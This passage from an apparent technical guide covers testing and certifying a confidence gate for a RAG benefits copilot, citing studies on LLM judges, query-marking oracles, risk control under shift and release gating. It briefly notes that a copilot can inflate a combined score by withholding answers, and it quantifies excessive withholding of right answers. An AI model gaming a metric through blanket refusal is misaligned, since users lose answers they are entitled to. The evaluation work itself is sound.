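A judge's replies can look sound even when its scores are unreliable. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether the same 1,200 answers stuck to their sources. The cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, always returned well-formed scores with plausible explanations, but its AUROC was only 0.60. GPT-4o reached 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on its best dataset. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a judge to be tested on cases from the same field, marked independently by two people, before its scores can block a release. They recommend at least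 100 cases, with at least 30 per cent in the smaller class.

Better instructions can improve a judge. The judge in *ELOQ* decides whether a reply recognises that a question is unanswerable. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised its agreement with people from 88 to 97 per cent. The prompt also tells it to fail any reply that begins with "Yes" and only later admits that the document doesn't say. This rule is sensible for a copilot too, since an employee may stop reading at "Yes".

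### A certificate that changed with the marking

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much the marking method matters for systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual method runs the system's query and a reference query on one database and accepts the answer if the results match. This is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. The study compared it with a stricter method that requires matching results on dozens of databases.

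In one test, four models were given 508 questions, with thresholds meant to limit risk to 10 per cent. Risk here is the share of all questions that received a wrong answer, so the share of released answers that were wrong would be higher. Under lenient marking, the measured risk was between 8.9 and 11.0 per cent. Under strict marking, the same thresholds gave 11.7 to 20.6 per cent, with increases for individual models of 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points.

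Two database experts then marked the answers from two of the models without seeing either method's verdict. The table shows the risk as a percentage.

| Model | Lenient marking | Strict marking | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8 | 20.3 | 17.2 |

The lenient method understated the experts' figure by 7 to 10 points. The strict method's estimate was too low for one model and too high for the other. The method accepted many answers that the experts called wrong, and the experts agreed with only about 37 per cent of its rejections.

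Some of the reference queries were faulty. One searched for a student under "timmothy" in lower case, but the database stored "Timmothy", so it found nothing and the model's correct answer counted as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5 per cent of the questions had a faulty reference. A benefits office can find similar faults in its test set by rereading the reference answer whenever the copilot's answer differs from it.

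The study also found that confidence scores looked better when the same databases were used to calculate them and to do the marking. This happened in all 16 comparisons of scores that depended on query results. A builder should therefore not use the gate's own support checker as the judge. If the checker accepts a wrong age limit when the gate runs, it will probably accept it again when it marks the test, so the error won't be counted in the measured risk.

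### What to report

A test report should give risk, coverage and false withholding for each question type and each user group. The next table does this for the strict benefits gate, with an invented split between full-time and part-time staff.

| Questions | Number | Coverage | Wrong among released | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, full-time staff | 600 | 78% | 10 of 469 (2.1%) | 81 of 540 (15%) |
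| Answerable, part-time staff | 100 | 50% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| In scope, but no document answers them | 240 | 1.7% | 4 of 4 | – |
| Out of scope | 60 | 0% | – | – |
| All | 1,000 | 52% | 19 of 523 (3.6%) | 126 of 630 (20%) |

Part-time staff get a much worse service than the overall risk of 3.6 per cent suggests, because the gate withholds half of their right answers and they still receive more wrong ones. One possible cause is that the plan documents put the rules for part-time staff in an appendix that the search often misses. For unanswerable questions, coverage is the useful figure, because every released answer counts as wrong. The counts matter as well as the percentages, because 50 released answers would be too few to certify a 5 per cent limit for part-time staff even if none were wrong.

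A copilot can easily improve a single combined score by withholding more answers. UAEval4RAG's joint score gives 70 per cent of the weight to correct answers and 30 per cent to acceptable replies to unanswerable requests. A copilot that answered nothing would score 30 if it refused every unanswerable request acceptably, slightly more than the 29.2 Gemini Pro scored in one test.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. On questions from MuSiQue, the strictest of three prompts in the UAEval4RAG experiments raised the share of acceptable replies from 62 to 88 per cent but cut correct answers from 49 to 16 per cent. With the published weights, the default prompt scores about 53 and the strictest about 38. If the weights are swapped, the strictest prompt scores higher, by about 66 to 58. A team that sees the separate figures can decide whether the gain in acceptable replies justifies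 the loss of correct answers. When comparing two versions of a gate, the team should also match their coverage.

### When questions, documents or the model change

A gate can exceed its risk limit when the mix of users changes, even if they ask the same questions as before. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for a mix of easy and hard multiple-choice questions, with a risk limit of 10 per cent. When the mix shifted, the gate exceeded the limit in up to 47 per cent of trials. In a test without a shift, calibrating thresholds for separate groups instead reduced the share of trials over the limit from 11 per cent to zero for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85 to 48 per cent.

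Unfamiliar questions cause similar problems. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on two small models that choose from fixed options. They tested nine changes, including new subjects, different frequencies of each answer, requests that no specific option covered and reworded options. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model. A threshold on the probability of the top option exceeded its 10 per cent limit in 15 tests with the smaller model and 5 with the larger. A threshold on a learned score, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, exceeded the limit in 5 and 3 tests respectively.

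A stricter threshold can't always solve this. On bank customers' requests and financial news posts, even the most confident 5 per cent of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30 to 60 per cent of the time. Neither study tested free-text answers from documents, so the exact rates may not apply to a copilot. A benefits office's certificate will probably still weaken at times, for example during annual enrolment, when many employees ask about plans they have never used.

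The team can watch for such changes by counting questions on each topic. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each option was chosen in the latest 50 decisions with its usual frequency. This comparison detected 95 to 99 per cent of the changes in answer frequencies, while alarms based on confidence or embeddings missed them. But the changes hadn't made the models less accurate, so an alarm is a reason to mark a new sample of answers and doesn't by itself show that the gate has become less reliable.

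New documents can make the test set wrong. If the company publishes a page on hearing aids, the test question about them becomes answerable, and withholding the answer becomes a mistake. Each test question should therefore link to the passage that answers it or be marked unanswerable. When a document changes, the team can then review the questions linked to it and check whether the new text answers any of those marked unanswerable.

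A new model changes both the drafts and the confidence scores, so the old marks and thresholds no longer apply. The team should recalibrate before users see the new version:

1. Run the calibration questions through the new version and mark the new drafts.
2. Refit any probe or combined score, then choose new thresholds.
3. Certify the result on marked questions that nobody used in the first two steps.
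4. Run the new version alongside the old one on live questions without showing its answers, and compare what each would release.

The same applies to a new prompt, search engine or support checker. A hosted model can change without notice, so the team should lock its version where the provider allows it and run a small set of questions every day to detect changes. Changes to the judge matter too, and Zeloni and colleagues discard their validation of a judge as soon as its model or version changes.

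### Sampling what users never see

Employees may report a wrong answer, but they can't report a right answer that the gate withheld, because they never saw it. If the team reviews only complaints and released answers, it will tend to make the gate stricter without noticing how many right answers are being withheld. People should therefore grade random samples of both released and withheld answers.

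For the strict benefits gate, a random sample of 50 released answers would contain about 2 wrong ones, while a sample of 50 withheld questions would contain about 13 that the copilot would have answered correctly. Small samples therefore reveal excessive withholding much sooner than they reveal a rise in risk.

The log alone isn't enough to find all of these cases. Of the 126 right answers that the strict gate withholds, the sufficiency check stops 41 before the copilot has written a draft. The team needs to generate drafts afterwards for a sample of the questions stopped by this check, without sending the drafts to anyone. It can sample important topics more heavily, as long as it records the sampling rates and corrects for them in the totals.

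### Failing open and failing closed

A check sometimes returns no verdict because a service times out or a model's reply is malformed. A gate that fails open releases the answer anyway, while one that fails closed withholds it.

Zeloni and colleagues designed AGO to decide whether a new version of a RAG system is ready for release, but its handling of checks that time out or otherwise fail to run also suits a live gate. Builders can set each of its local rules to fail open or closed. Every run of a rule produces a record, so a timeout appears in the results and isn't mistaken for a successful check.

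AGO also checks that the judge's reply is a valid score from 0 to 1. It rounds tiny overshoots, such as 1.005, to the nearest end of the scale. If the judge returns text instead of a number, or a score such as 7, AGO treats the reply as an error, marks that measure as failed and sends the case to a person. Scoring such a reply as 0 would make a judge error look like a very bad answer, and lowering a 7 to 1 would pass the answer with the highest possible score.

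The gate also needs to handle malformed drafts. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's tests, the smallest model often produced malformed replies, such as citation marks with no answer text. A simple program that turned these into abstentions lowered the risk among answered questions from 81 to 46 per cent, with no observed loss of correct answers.

For the benefits copilot, the access-rights and support checks should fail closed, meaning that the gate withholds the answer if either check can't run. Without the support check, about one draft in eight would be wrong, and timeouts may be most common on long documents, where errors are also more likely. The scope check can fail open because the later checks still run. When a check fails closed, the gate should retry it once and, if it fails again, show the notice for a technical failure. The log should record these failures separately from real gaps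 in the documents, so that an outage isn't mistaken for a loss of competence.

### Deciding whether to release a new version

As a release gate, AGO tests a whole RAG system and never counts missing evidence as a pass. It either promotes the new version, sends it for manual review, blocks it, or reports that there isn't enough evidence to evaluate it.

To compare versions, AGO estimates the probability that the new one is worse by more than a set margin:

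ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ)

where p_A and p_B are the pass rates of the old and new versions and δ is the margin, 3 percentage points by default. Its stricter setting sends a version for review if ρ is at least 0.4 and blocks it at 0.8.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose pass rate was 5 points lower. A rule that compared only the measured pass rates promoted 29 to 42 per cent of these versions, depending on the number of test cases. AGO promoted 22 to 35 per cent, and more than a fifth even with 200 cases. It also blocked 24 to 49 per cent of unchanged versions or sent them for review. A test of a few dozen questions can therefore detect a collapse in quality but not a moderate decline.

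A release gate also needs more than one measure. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate that ran 38 times on a marketing assistant in development. It checked task success, context retention, delay, safety and the share of answers with evidence. The gate rejected two versions outright, but would have promoted both without the evidence measure. This single case study doesn't show how many faults the gate missed.

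During that study, the test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate fell as the questions became harder. A team that adds each new failure to its tests will see the same effect. The team should keep a fixed set of questions for comparing versions and report results on new questions separately.

### Acceptance checklist

The benefits office can accept the gate if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

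- Does the test set include unanswerable questions on covered topics, and has someone checked them against the whole document collection?
- Have two people marked at least 100 of this copilot's answers, and does the team know how many wrong answers its judge misses?
- Is the upper bound on risk within the agreed limit on questions that nobody used for tuning, with a separate result for pensions?
- Has the office seen and accepted the rate of false withholding for each group of employees?
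- Has the team switched off each check in turn and confirmed that the gate withholds or releases answers as planned?
- Does someone mark both released and withheld answers every month?
- Is a named person responsible for recalibrating after each change, and can that person restore the previous version the same day?
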